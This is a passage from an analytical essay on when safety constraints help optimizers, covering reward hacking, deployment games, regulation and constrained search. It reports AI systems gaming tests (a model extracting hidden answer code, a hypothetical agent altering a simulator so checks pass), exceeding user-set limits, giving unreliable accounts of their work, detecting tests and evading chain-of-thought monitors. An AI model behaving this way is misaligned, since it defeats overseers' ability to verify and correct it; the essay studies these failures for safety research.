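The point at which more optimization starts to do harm varies widely. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward climbed during training while its accuracy fell by 0.43 on 320 test questions. The training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy dropped from 0.50 after 15 training steps to 0.33 after 45 of a planned 476, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. Only an extremely tight limit on divergence could have prevented this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work showing that true reward may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, so developers can't assume that a moderate amount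 of optimization is safe.

### When the treatment of cheating decides the score

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much the choice of measure can matter. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

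| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Tests that accept any passing answer are a proxy for doing the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores far higher on that proxy than under METR's rules.

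METR rescored the attempts but did not rerun the tasks with the exploits blocked, so the table does not show the effect of a ban on cheating. METR found that the model sometimes picks policy X and learned how X scores under different rules, but not whether the model would have found policy Y if X had been unavailable. A model that can't cheat may solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so its horizon could be longer than 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't show the effect of a ban either, because it leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

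### The case for fixing the objective instead

In all these examples, an ideal optimizer of the true objective would need no constraint. It would choose Y from the three policies without any ban, spend exactly θ and approve the right borrowers. A constrained proxy optimizer can at best match that result.

A sceptic can go further and say that the constraint was part of the objective all along. If every banned policy has a lower proxy score than every permitted one, an ideal optimizer behaves as if the ban were in force. On this view, a developer who bans X has corrected the proxy, and the improvement comes from that correction. The logic is fair, but a developer choosing between a constraint and a better objective will still want to know which is easier to get right.

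Choosing a helpful constraint often takes less knowledge than correcting the objective. The company could set its cap without knowing θ. Equal Opportunity can restore the best lending rule without anyone knowing how the records went wrong, whereas giving more weight to the good borrowers in B works only for some kinds of bias. Blum and Stangl show that the reweighting they consider fails when some records are missing and others are mislabelled. Some constraints require very little knowledge of the true objective. Banning one of the three policies at random gains nearly 22 points on average, because removing X gains 65 and removing either of the others has no effect. The developer only has to suspect that the policy the proxy ranks first is worse than the one it ranks second.

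An optimizer that allowed correctly for the errors in its proxy would not need the constraint either. One of Aouad and colleagues' proofs uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given all the comparisons collected. For any policy based on that information, average true reward equals average proxy reward, so more optimization never lowers average true reward and a tighter limit can't raise it. This seems to be the best reason to expect the benefit of constraints to disappear eventually, but the conditions are demanding. The system has to start with accurate beliefs about how its evidence relates to what people want, and it has to care about the true reward. The engineer has no uncertainty, and the cap still helps because she wants something different. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how a designer who can't tell whether an AI wants to help or to do harm can limit the AI's information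 and discretion so that the worst outcome stays tolerable.

### What happens as optimizers improve

If the proxy stays fixed while the optimizer improves, a constraint can become more valuable. A weak optimizer may never find X and choose Y or Z instead, in which case a ban on X does nothing. Once the optimizer is strong enough to find X, the ban is worth 65 points.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument. It describes a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one reduces the outage count by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes make a serious blackout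 much more likely.

Their main theorem shows that a proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward for a fully capable agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold. p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when pursuing an arbitrary objective gives worse results relative to the threshold. They suggest that a real coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes of this information.

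That estimate depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If the threshold is 0.5, the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective enters the formula as 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting groups of outcomes share a value, but the groups are still independent. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, so the result is stronger evidence that the danger exists than that it is unavoidable.

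They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how little information a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy combined with some limit on optimization does better than the best policy chosen without knowing the environment or the true reward. The theorem requires only that some of those uninformed policies turn out better than others. It doesn't show that the gain is large or where a developer should set the limit.

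In practice, developers keep improving their proxies, which reduces the benefit of constraints. The best cap saves the company 4b³/3, where b is the engineer's bias, so halving the bias from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts the saving to an eighth, from 0.036 to 0.0045. The benefit of constraints therefore grows only if optimizers improve at exploiting proxies faster than developers improve at writing them. There is some evidence of this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between proxy and true reward grows with the strength of optimization, and that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the growth but helps less each time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It cautions that prompts and the wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat, so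 a single high rate doesn't establish a trend.

Stronger optimizers are also better at getting around a constraint. Suppose the policy set contains a fourth policy, W, with a proxy score of 99 and a true score of 15. Banning X now leads the optimizer to W, and the true score falls from 20 to 15. Marklund and colleagues likewise argue that a designer can usually patch any identified failure in a reward function, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. As the policy set grows, bans on particular exploits are likely to become less reliable.

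Broad limits, such as a cap on spending or on divergence from a trusted model, don't require anyone to foresee each exploit, but they also rule out good policies that nobody has thought of. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting capability limits the value a system can produce. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that this loss can be large enough to make a capable agent with somewhat different values a better choice, for particular kinds of decision, than a perfectly aligned one that can do much less. Trusting an agent with every possible decision, however, requires near-perfect alignment.

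## Constraints that change how others behave

People who deal with a powerful system usually care about what it could do as well as what it does. If they can see a constraint, they may trust the system with more. The third premise of the subset argument would then be false, because a policy would no longer be worth the same whichever set it came from.

### A deployment game

Suppose a person can deploy an AI system or leave it switched off. Once deployed, the AI either does the work as agreed or exploits the person. Both sides know the payoffs.

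| Outcome | AI's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stays switched off | 1 | 0 |
| The AI keeps faith | 5 | 5 |
| The AI exploits the person | 10 | −5 |

An ideal optimizer that is free to exploit the person will do so, because it gets 10 by exploiting and 5 otherwise. The person foresees this and leaves the AI off, since they get 0 that way and −5 if exploited. The AI then gets 1. If the person can see that a constraint removes the option to exploit, they deploy the AI and both get 5, which is 4 more than the AI gets without the constraint.

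The gain comes from what the person believes. If the person assigns probability q to the AI being constrained, deploying it is worth 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5 on average. The person therefore deploys it when q is at least one half, assuming they still deploy it when the average value is exactly zero.

| AI's payoff | q below one half | q at least one half |
|---|---|---|
| Free to exploit | 1 | 10 |
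| Constrained | 1 | 5 |

Within each column, the constrained AI never does better than the free one, so the subset argument holds as long as the person's belief stays fixed. The constraint helps the AI only if it moves the person from the first column to the second. A secret constraint can't do this, so it either changes nothing or lowers the AI's performance by 5 units.

The more a person could lose by deploying an AI, the more confident they must be that it is faithful. If they gain g from a faithful AI and lose l to an exploitative one, deployment is worthwhile when q, the probability that the AI is faithful, is at least l/(g + l). With g at 5 and l at 95, q must reach 0.95. If l is 4,995, q must reach 0.999. People therefore won't deploy a system that could do enormous damage if they think its constraint is merely likely to hold.

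### Schelling on giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of reasoning famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A company that creditors can't sue will struggle to borrow, because they can't enforce its promise to repay. Another example is a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim will promise silence, but has no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something he could be blackmailed for, or do something of that kind in front of the kidnapper, so that he has a reason to stay silent.

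Both the victim and the unconstrained AI would benefit from losing an option that they will later have an incentive to use.

A visible constraint can also help one side entirely at the other's expense. If two bargainers must agree on how to split $10, and one visibly can't accept less than $8, the other may settle for $2. In the deployment game the constraint helps both sides, but it helps the person only because it removes the option that hurts them.

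### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always takes the action that best serves its own aims. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate in return, even when cheating would serve its aims better, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximizer. If everyone could recognize everyone else's disposition, only constrained maximizers would benefit from cooperation.

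Gauthier accepted that people can read each other only imperfectly, and worked out how well they need to do it. Suppose that two cooperators get 2/3 each and two cheats get 1/3 each, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 1 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools one of them. The average payoffs are then

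constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)e/3

straightforward: 1/3 + 2re/3.

The constrained maximizer does better when p/e exceeds 1 + 1/r. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers must recognize each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio must exceed eleven.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests an objection. It describes a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make his actions under its influence rational. Similarly, becoming a constrained maximizer may be beneficial even if it isn't rational to keep any particular agreement. In the deployment game, an AI that reconsiders after deployment will again compare 5 with 10 and choose 10. The objection is serious for a person who can reconsider,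 but weaker for an AI whose designer has chosen its whole policy in advance, because an AI that can't revise its policy has no later choice to make.

Holly Smith objected that two constrained maximizers might never start cooperating. If each cooperates only when it expects the other to, mutual cheating fits their dispositions just as well as mutual cooperation. Peter Danielson, who wrote such dispositions as computer programs for *Artificial Morality* (1992), found one that was more profitable than constrained maximization. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only when it must to get the other's cooperation, and it exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless. This is a problem for the hope that commercial pressure alone will produce safe systems, because the most profitable disposition may be to deal honestly only with customers who check and to exploit the rest.

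### Programs that read each other

In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004), dispositions are completely transparent because each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose both players, facing Gauthier's payoffs, submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. The two programs cooperate, and each player gets 2/3. If one player submits any other program, the opponent's program cheats and that player gets at most 1/3, so neither gains by switching.

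Tennenholtz showed that players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in this way, as long as each gets at least what it could secure alone. Some of these outcomes are very lopsided. For example, one player can use a program that cheats now and then but requires the other player to cooperate every time, and transparency makes this unfair commitment credible.

The identical-text rule is also fragile, since one extra space would end the cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. A theorem in logic ensures that two such programs do cooperate, even if different people wrote them. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) offers a simpler design, which cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its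 move. The small chance of cooperating without a simulation ensures that the chain of simulations eventually ends. These designs largely answer Smith's objection for programs that can read each other. Current AI models don't fit that assumption well, because even if a developer publishes every number inside a model, nobody can yet use those numbers to prove that the model will cooperate.

### When the optimizer could have bound itself

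A defender of the subset argument can accept all of this and reply that the AI could make its choice earlier. Suppose the AI's policy set includes publicly binding itself before the person decides. Staying free leads to a payoff of 1 and binding itself leads to 5, so an ideal optimizer binds itself. An outside rule against exploitation would also give it 5, so the rule doesn't raise its payoff. Each policy's payoff now accounts for the person's reaction, so the third premise and the subset argument hold again.

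An outside constraint can help an ideal optimizer by changing how others behave only if the optimizer couldn't have made an equally credible commitment itself. This condition is often met. An ideal optimizer finds the best policy in its set, but the set may not include a way to convince a stranger. The kidnapped man, for example, may be perfectly rational and still have no damaging secret to confess that would make his promise of silence credible.

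People may also trust a compulsory limit more than a voluntary one, because whoever adopted a voluntary limit can drop it. If a promise raises q to 0.4 and a law raises it to 0.9, only the law gets the AI deployed. Strictly, the promise and the law are different policies, because only the law comes with an enforcer, and the optimizer can't choose an enforcer that doesn't exist.

### Regulation that developers would choose

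Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a case in which ideal optimizers need such an enforcer. One firm builds a general-purpose AI model, and a second, the specialist, adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and the firms agree beforehand how to split it. Each then decides in turn how much safety to add. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for the first firm's model, the finished product or both.

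In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split revenue equally, the general developer, which adds a, earns half the final level minus a², and the specialist, which adds b, earns half the final level minus b². Each firm adds only 0.25, because it pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives only half the resulting revenue. Their combined profit would be highest if each added 0.5.

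| Minimum safety level | Final safety | General developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The last rule removes options from both firms, doubles safety and raises each payoff by a third. The firms can't reach this result through an informal agreement. If the developer adds its 0.5, the specialist gets a higher payoff, about 0.31, by adding only 0.25 instead of the agreed 0.5. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it gets with no agreement, so it doesn't add the 0.5. Laufer and colleagues conclude that both firms would be willing to pay for regulation, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for it. In this example, the two firms would pay up to 0.125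 in total.

The first reply applies here too. Suppose the specialist could credibly promise to add 0.5 if the developer does, and only 0.25 otherwise. The developer would then choose 0.5, and both would get 0.25 without regulation. The law helps because the specialist will want to break that promise when its turn comes.

The second row of the table shows that a weak rule can backfire by lowering safety. When only the specialist must reach 0.49, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work, so safety ends up slightly lower than with no rule. With an equal split, this happens for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, and safety can fall by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the specialist backfires in every game of this form in which both firms receive part of the revenue. They also prove that some slightly stricter pair of rules,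 one for each firm, always leaves both better off.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real markets. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, and finds that minimum safety levels don't backfire. They raise investment in safety whether they apply to the provider or its customers, but strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Competition already leads the customers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, so requiring more of them doesn't solve the problem that Laufer's two firms have. The provider may still invest too little, because it doesn't capture all the benefit.

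Safety rules can raise a developer's profit even when they make its product less capable. Laufer and colleagues extend their model to let firms invest in performance as well as safety. In this version, firms under safety rules invest less in performance when working on both at once is especially expensive.

### Human-like play in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and reveal their moves at the same time. Players rarely make much progress without help from others. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so each must infer from past moves who is likely to cooperate.

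Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), trained an AI player called Diplodocus to play no-press Diplomacy. Programs can master chess by playing against copies of themselves, but in Diplomacy the copies may settle on conventions that human players don't share, and then do badly among humans. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to imitate human moves and penalized Diplodocus for departing from it. Roughly, Diplodocus maximized its expected score minus λ times the KL divergence between its own policy and the imitation model's.

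In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, two versions of Diplodocus had the two highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. They ranked first and third in a rating model that accounted for the strength of opponents.

This 2022 result is only loosely an example of a constraint that helps because others can see it. The human players saw Diplodocus's moves but not the penalty, and an ideal optimizer that knew how people respond to each move could have chosen the same moves without any penalty. The fourth premise also fails, because the imitation model gave Diplodocus information about its opponents that self-play lacked. The result is better evidence that an optimizer must prepare for the opponents it will face than that a visible restriction raises its score.

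### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced something close to the deployment game in September 2026, when it shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model a few weeks before a planned October release. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to stop before finishing them, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

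The public never benefited from the model's extra persistence because OpenAI didn't trust it to stay within its authorized scope. A less persistent version that reliably did so might have been worth more to the company, even if it finished fewer tasks. So a developer that counts only completed tasks may overestimate how much a constraint reduces a model's value, since a model that fails the safety review completes no tasks for customers.

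The case doesn't establish how large this effect is. OpenAI was judging its own product, and might have decided differently with a weaker rival or a looser standard. The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months after the company scrapped its predecessor. The new model also wasn't better behaved in every respect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short.

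### Constraints that nobody can verify

A person who can't verify a constraint will reward whatever makes an AI look constrained. Suppose the person deploys any AI that passes a test. Constrained AIs always pass, and unconstrained ones pass with probability f. A constrained AI gets 5. An unconstrained AI gets 10 if it passes and 1 if it fails, so it averages 1 + 9f, which is 1.9 at f = 0.1 and 8.2 at f = 0.8. The constraint raises the AI's average result only if f is below 4/9.

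The person may keep deploying AIs even after faking is the better strategy. If 40 per cent of AIs are constrained and f is 0.6, a pass raises the probability that an AI is constrained to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), or about 53 per cent. That is just enough to justify deployment, yet an unconstrained AI averages 6.4. If developers respond by building more unconstrained systems, the constrained share will fall. Below 37.5 per cent, a pass no longer justifies deployment, and even a constrained AI gets only 1.

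More capable systems are probably better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them, so f may rise with capability. The evidence on the Astra models shows how hard f is to estimate, though it doesn't show that they fake good behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. Both findings can be right because the tests were different, but anyone who saw only the first result would have been much too confident that GPT-6 Astra would behave well in the simulation.

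OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Even within one setting, a model that passes 300 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. According to OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* had already pointed out that a model can score better on alignment tests while becoming harder to monitor in this way.

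This problem is much less severe for constraints outside the model. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. An engineer can check a network connection without trusting what the model reports about itself, although a very capable model may find a connection that the engineer missed. But a model without internet access can't do honest work that requires it, so a constraint that is easy to verify may reduce performance more than one that forbids only exploitation. Regulation depends on verification too. Laufer's firms benefit because the regulator enforces the safety level they actually reach. If the regulator could see only test scores, the specialist might spend its money on passing the test, and the developer would again have little reason to add its 0.5.

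## Constraints that help a limited search

If an optimizer can examine only some of its policies, a constraint can help even when the objective is right and nobody reacts to the constraint. Suppose the true scores of a system's policies are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A safety constraint removes the worst half of the policies and the best twentieth, so the remaining scores are spread evenly between 50 and 95. The system draws k policies at random, measures each one's score exactly and keeps the best.

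On average, k random draws divide a range into k + 1 equal gaps, and the best draw has k of those gaps below it. The expected scores are therefore

without the constraint: 100k/(k + 1)

with the constraint: 50 + 45k/(k + 1).

| Draws k | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 86 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 99 | 99 | 94.6 |

When the system draws only a few policies, the constraint helps mainly by excluding bad ones. As the number of draws grows, the system would find a good policy even without the constraint, and excluding the top twentieth of policies starts to reduce performance.

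If the permitted scores run from a to b, the constraint's average advantage with k draws is [a − (100 − b)k]/(k + 1), which reaches zero at k = a/(100 − b). In this example, that is 50/5, or ten draws. A constraint that removed the worst 50% of policies and the best 1% would help for fewer than 50 draws, and one that removed only the worst half would help at any finite number. A ban unrelated to policies' scores leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so it makes no difference on average. If a ban removes only high-scoring policies, it lowers the average result from the first draw.

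The model also requires that the system can draw permitted policies directly. If it instead draws four policies from the whole set and then discards the forbidden ones, an average of 1.8 remain, and the best of these can't beat the best of the original four. The ban helps only if it steers the search before the system uses a trial on a bad policy, or if checking whether a policy is permitted takes much less work than measuring its score. A ban on school streets meets this condition because a planner can delete those streets from its map, but a ban on any route that later turns out to cause complaints does not.

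### Pruning a combinatorial search

Computer scientists deliberately add constraints of this kind when searching for objects that are hard to construct. In *Streamlined Constraint Reasoning*, Gomes and Sellmann (2004) studied solutions to small versions of a problem, noted regularities in them, and searched larger versions only for solutions with the same regularities. They called these requirements streamlining constraints, or streamliners. In a search for one kind of magic square, for example, they required the small and large numbers to be spread evenly across the grid.

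A streamliner can remove every solution. *Streamlined Constraint Reasoning via CNN Pattern Recognition on Enumerated Solutions* (2026) contrasts streamliners with two kinds of constraint that cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. An implied constraint is already true of every solution, so it removes none. A symmetry-breaking constraint removes mirror images and other equivalent copies but keeps at least one solution from each equivalent set.

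Despite that risk, streamliners can help a search find solutions that nobody had found without them. A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, and it is spatially balanced if the total distance between symbols is the same for every pair. Agricultural researchers use such squares to lay out field trials. *Streamlining Local Search for Spatially Balanced Latin Squares* reports squares with up to 35 rows, while earlier methods had reached only 18. The unrestricted set also contained these squares, so an ideal search would have found them without streamliners.

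Language models can write streamliners. In *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models*, Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider (2024) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for extra constraints on seven kinds of problem and tested them on about 15 small instances of each. Some of the constraints that did well on those instances cut solving time by up to 99 per cent.

Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider then turned to Latin rectangles, which have fewer rows than columns and usually can't be perfectly balanced. In *Balancing Latin Rectangles with LLM-Generated Streamliners*, they improved the best known balance for 32 of 44 sizes. Some streamlined searches did better in three minutes than the original search did in four hours, though this comparison leaves out the time spent finding the streamliners. One of their methods tests five at a time for five hours and then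 runs the best three for four hours each, which takes up to 37 hours of solver time. They also point out that their method can't prove a rectangle is the best possible.

Two of their constraints worked differently. For rectangles with 4 rows and 12 columns, the record came from requiring each pair of mirrored cells in a row to add up to 13, which rules out many rectangles. For 4 rows and 11 columns, a better rectangle came from requiring that two different symbols not be zero distance apart. Zero distance was already impossible, so the constraint ruled out nothing. If the improvement wasn't luck, it came from giving the solver a fact it could have derived but hadn't used.

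These results are hard to carry over to safety constraints, because researchers select streamliners for speed, while a safety constraint has to stay even when it slows the search. In *Streamliners for Answer Set Programming*, Voboril, Gebser and colleagues (2026) discarded candidates that made solvable training problems unsolvable or slowed the solver on all of them. They also calculated their reported speed-ups of up to four or five times using the fastest version for each problem, including the original, so the results could not show a slowdown.

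Users of streamliners can also run the original search alongside the restricted one, as Voboril and colleagues suggested in 2024, so that they lose only some computing time if the streamliner removes every solution. But a developer who ran an unsafe system alongside the safe one and used whichever did better would no longer have a safety constraint.

### Fewer models to fit to limited data

Scarce data can make a restriction useful even when the search is perfect. Suppose the route planner must estimate the average delay at each of 50 junctions. These averages have a standard deviation of 2 minutes across junctions, and single readings at a junction vary around its average with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The planner can estimate each junction's delay separately, or a rule can require it to use one estimate for all of them. The rule only removes models, since the planner could already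 give every junction the same estimate.

With n readings per junction, the average squared error is 36/n for separate estimates and 4 + 36/(50n) for the single one. The 4 comes from ignoring real differences between junctions. The second term is small because the single estimate averages the noise over all 50n readings.

| Readings per junction | Error of separate estimates | Error of a single estimate |
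|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The separate estimates always fit the readings at least as well, as the subset argument implies. But fit to past readings is a proxy for accuracy on future days, and a poor one when there are few readings. The proxy improves with more data, and by the ninth reading the restriction reduces that accuracy.

Statisticians call restrictions of this kind *regularization*, and they usually prefer gentler ones. A common method penalizes each estimate for its distance from the overall average, which has the same effect as limiting those distances. With four readings per junction, moving every estimate about 69 per cent of the way towards the overall average reduces the error to about 2.9, which is lower than the error from either the separate estimates or the single one. A planner that knew how much junctions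 and readings vary would make this adjustment anyway, so a rule requiring it would not help it.

Only some safety constraints could have this effect. Banning vans from school streets, for example, doesn't improve the estimates at other junctions. A rule against policies with a short track record might improve results, because a policy with two or three trials can easily look excellent by luck. But it would also exclude some policies that really are excellent, and this drawback grows as testing becomes easier.

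### Denser feedback

A learning system may also fail because it gets too little feedback. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching the exit of a maze and nothing before that. If it starts by moving at random, it may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore often add small rewards for progress, a method called *reward shaping*.

Added rewards can change what the robot should do. If it gets a point for every step towards the exit and loses nothing for stepping back, it can pace between two squares and earn a point every two steps forever. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a real case. Researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal without penalizing it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

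Their solution gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for squares nearer the exit. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ again discounts later rewards. Over a run of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has potential zero, or if the run is endless and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That amount depends on the starting state alone, so every policy's total shifts equally and the best policy stays the best. In the maze, ignoring discounting, a step forward might earn 1 point and a step back cost 1, which makes pacing worthless.

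Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward based on the states and the action preserves the best policy in every environment. A badly chosen potential can still slow a learner down by drawing it into dead ends. The guarantee covers the best policy, which a limited learner may never find.

If an ideal optimizer's best policy is harmful, that policy is still the best after potential-based shaping. A penalty that deters an ideal optimizer from harm has to change the ranking of policies. Potential-based shaping can make a limited learner safer by leading it to safe policies sooner, but it can't make an ideal optimizer safer.

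The methods covered so far differ in whether they remove policies and in whether an ideal optimizer could lose by them.

| Method | Removes policies? | Could an ideal optimizer do worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Implied constraint | No | No |
| Symmetry-breaking constraint | Yes, but keeps an equivalent one | No |
| Streamliner | Usually | Yes |
| Restricted class of models | Yes | Yes |
| Potential-based shaping | No | No |
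| Other added rewards | No | Yes, on the original objective |

Regularization can belong to either of two rows. A hard limit removes models, whereas a penalty changes the objective and leaves every model available.

### Do aligned objectives guide the search?

Some proposals for a negative alignment tax rely on guidance. In 2024, Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and colleagues argued for such a tax, citing OpenAI's o1 models as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, a form of denser feedback, improves both its capability and its safety. A commenter replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it trained o1 this way.

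They were more excited about what they call prosocial algorithms. They suspect that human brains run processes for understanding and caring about other people, and that AI systems with similar processes would be both more capable and better aligned. Their examples include empathy, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want), and self-other overlap, in which a system represents others much as it represents itself. The common aim is to make other agents' interests part of the system's own objective. They expect such a system to predict how its decisions affect others and, by default, not to want to kill everyone.

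The proposal combines *modelling* other agents (predicting what they want and how they will react) with *valuing* their interests (giving those interests weight when choosing what to do). Modelling clearly makes a system more competent at negotiating, teaching or working in a team. But an agent can model others well without valuing their interests, as a confidence trickster does with a victim. The expected safety comes mainly from valuing, so if the competence comes from modelling alone, a purely commercial developer has a reason to build only the modelling.

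Valuing other people's welfare could still help a system learn to model them. Suppose only 5 per cent of encounters require the system to read people correctly to earn its own reward. If it is also rewarded when the people it meets do well, every encounter gives it feedback on how its actions affected them, so it gets twenty times as much feedback. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, but a developer could get similar feedback by rewarding the system for predicting people's reactions accurately, without rewarding it for their welfare.

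Valuing others might also save a system from its own mistakes. Suppose dealing fairly always earns 5 points. Exploiting the other side earns 8 in one encounter out of ten and nothing in the rest, because the other side notices and walks away. A system that always deals fairly averages 5. If a system judges each encounter separately and gets a fraction e of them wrong, it averages

0.9 × 5(1 − e) + 0.1 × (8 − 3e) = 5.3 − 4.8e.

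Concern for others raises a system's average score when its error rate, e, is above 1/16. A system that misjudges a fifth of its encounters averages 4.3 and would do better if it were always fair. At an error rate of 1 per cent it averages 5.25, and concern for others would lower that average by a quarter of a point.

In this example, better modelling removes the advantage of valuing others, because the system learns which people it can safely cheat. The advantage also doesn't require any concern for others, since a fixed rule to deal fairly would produce the same behaviour and the same score.

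An experiment could separate the effect of predicting others from the effect of valuing their welfare by training four versions of a system. One would get extra training to predict others, one a reward for others' welfare, one both, and one neither. The developer would then score all four on tasks where only the system's own results count. If the welfare reward improved those results even in systems already trained to predict others, valuing others would have a benefit beyond that of predicting them. Berg and colleagues describe the idea of a negative alignment tax as fairly speculative, and their post doesn't report such a test.

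### The Porter hypothesis

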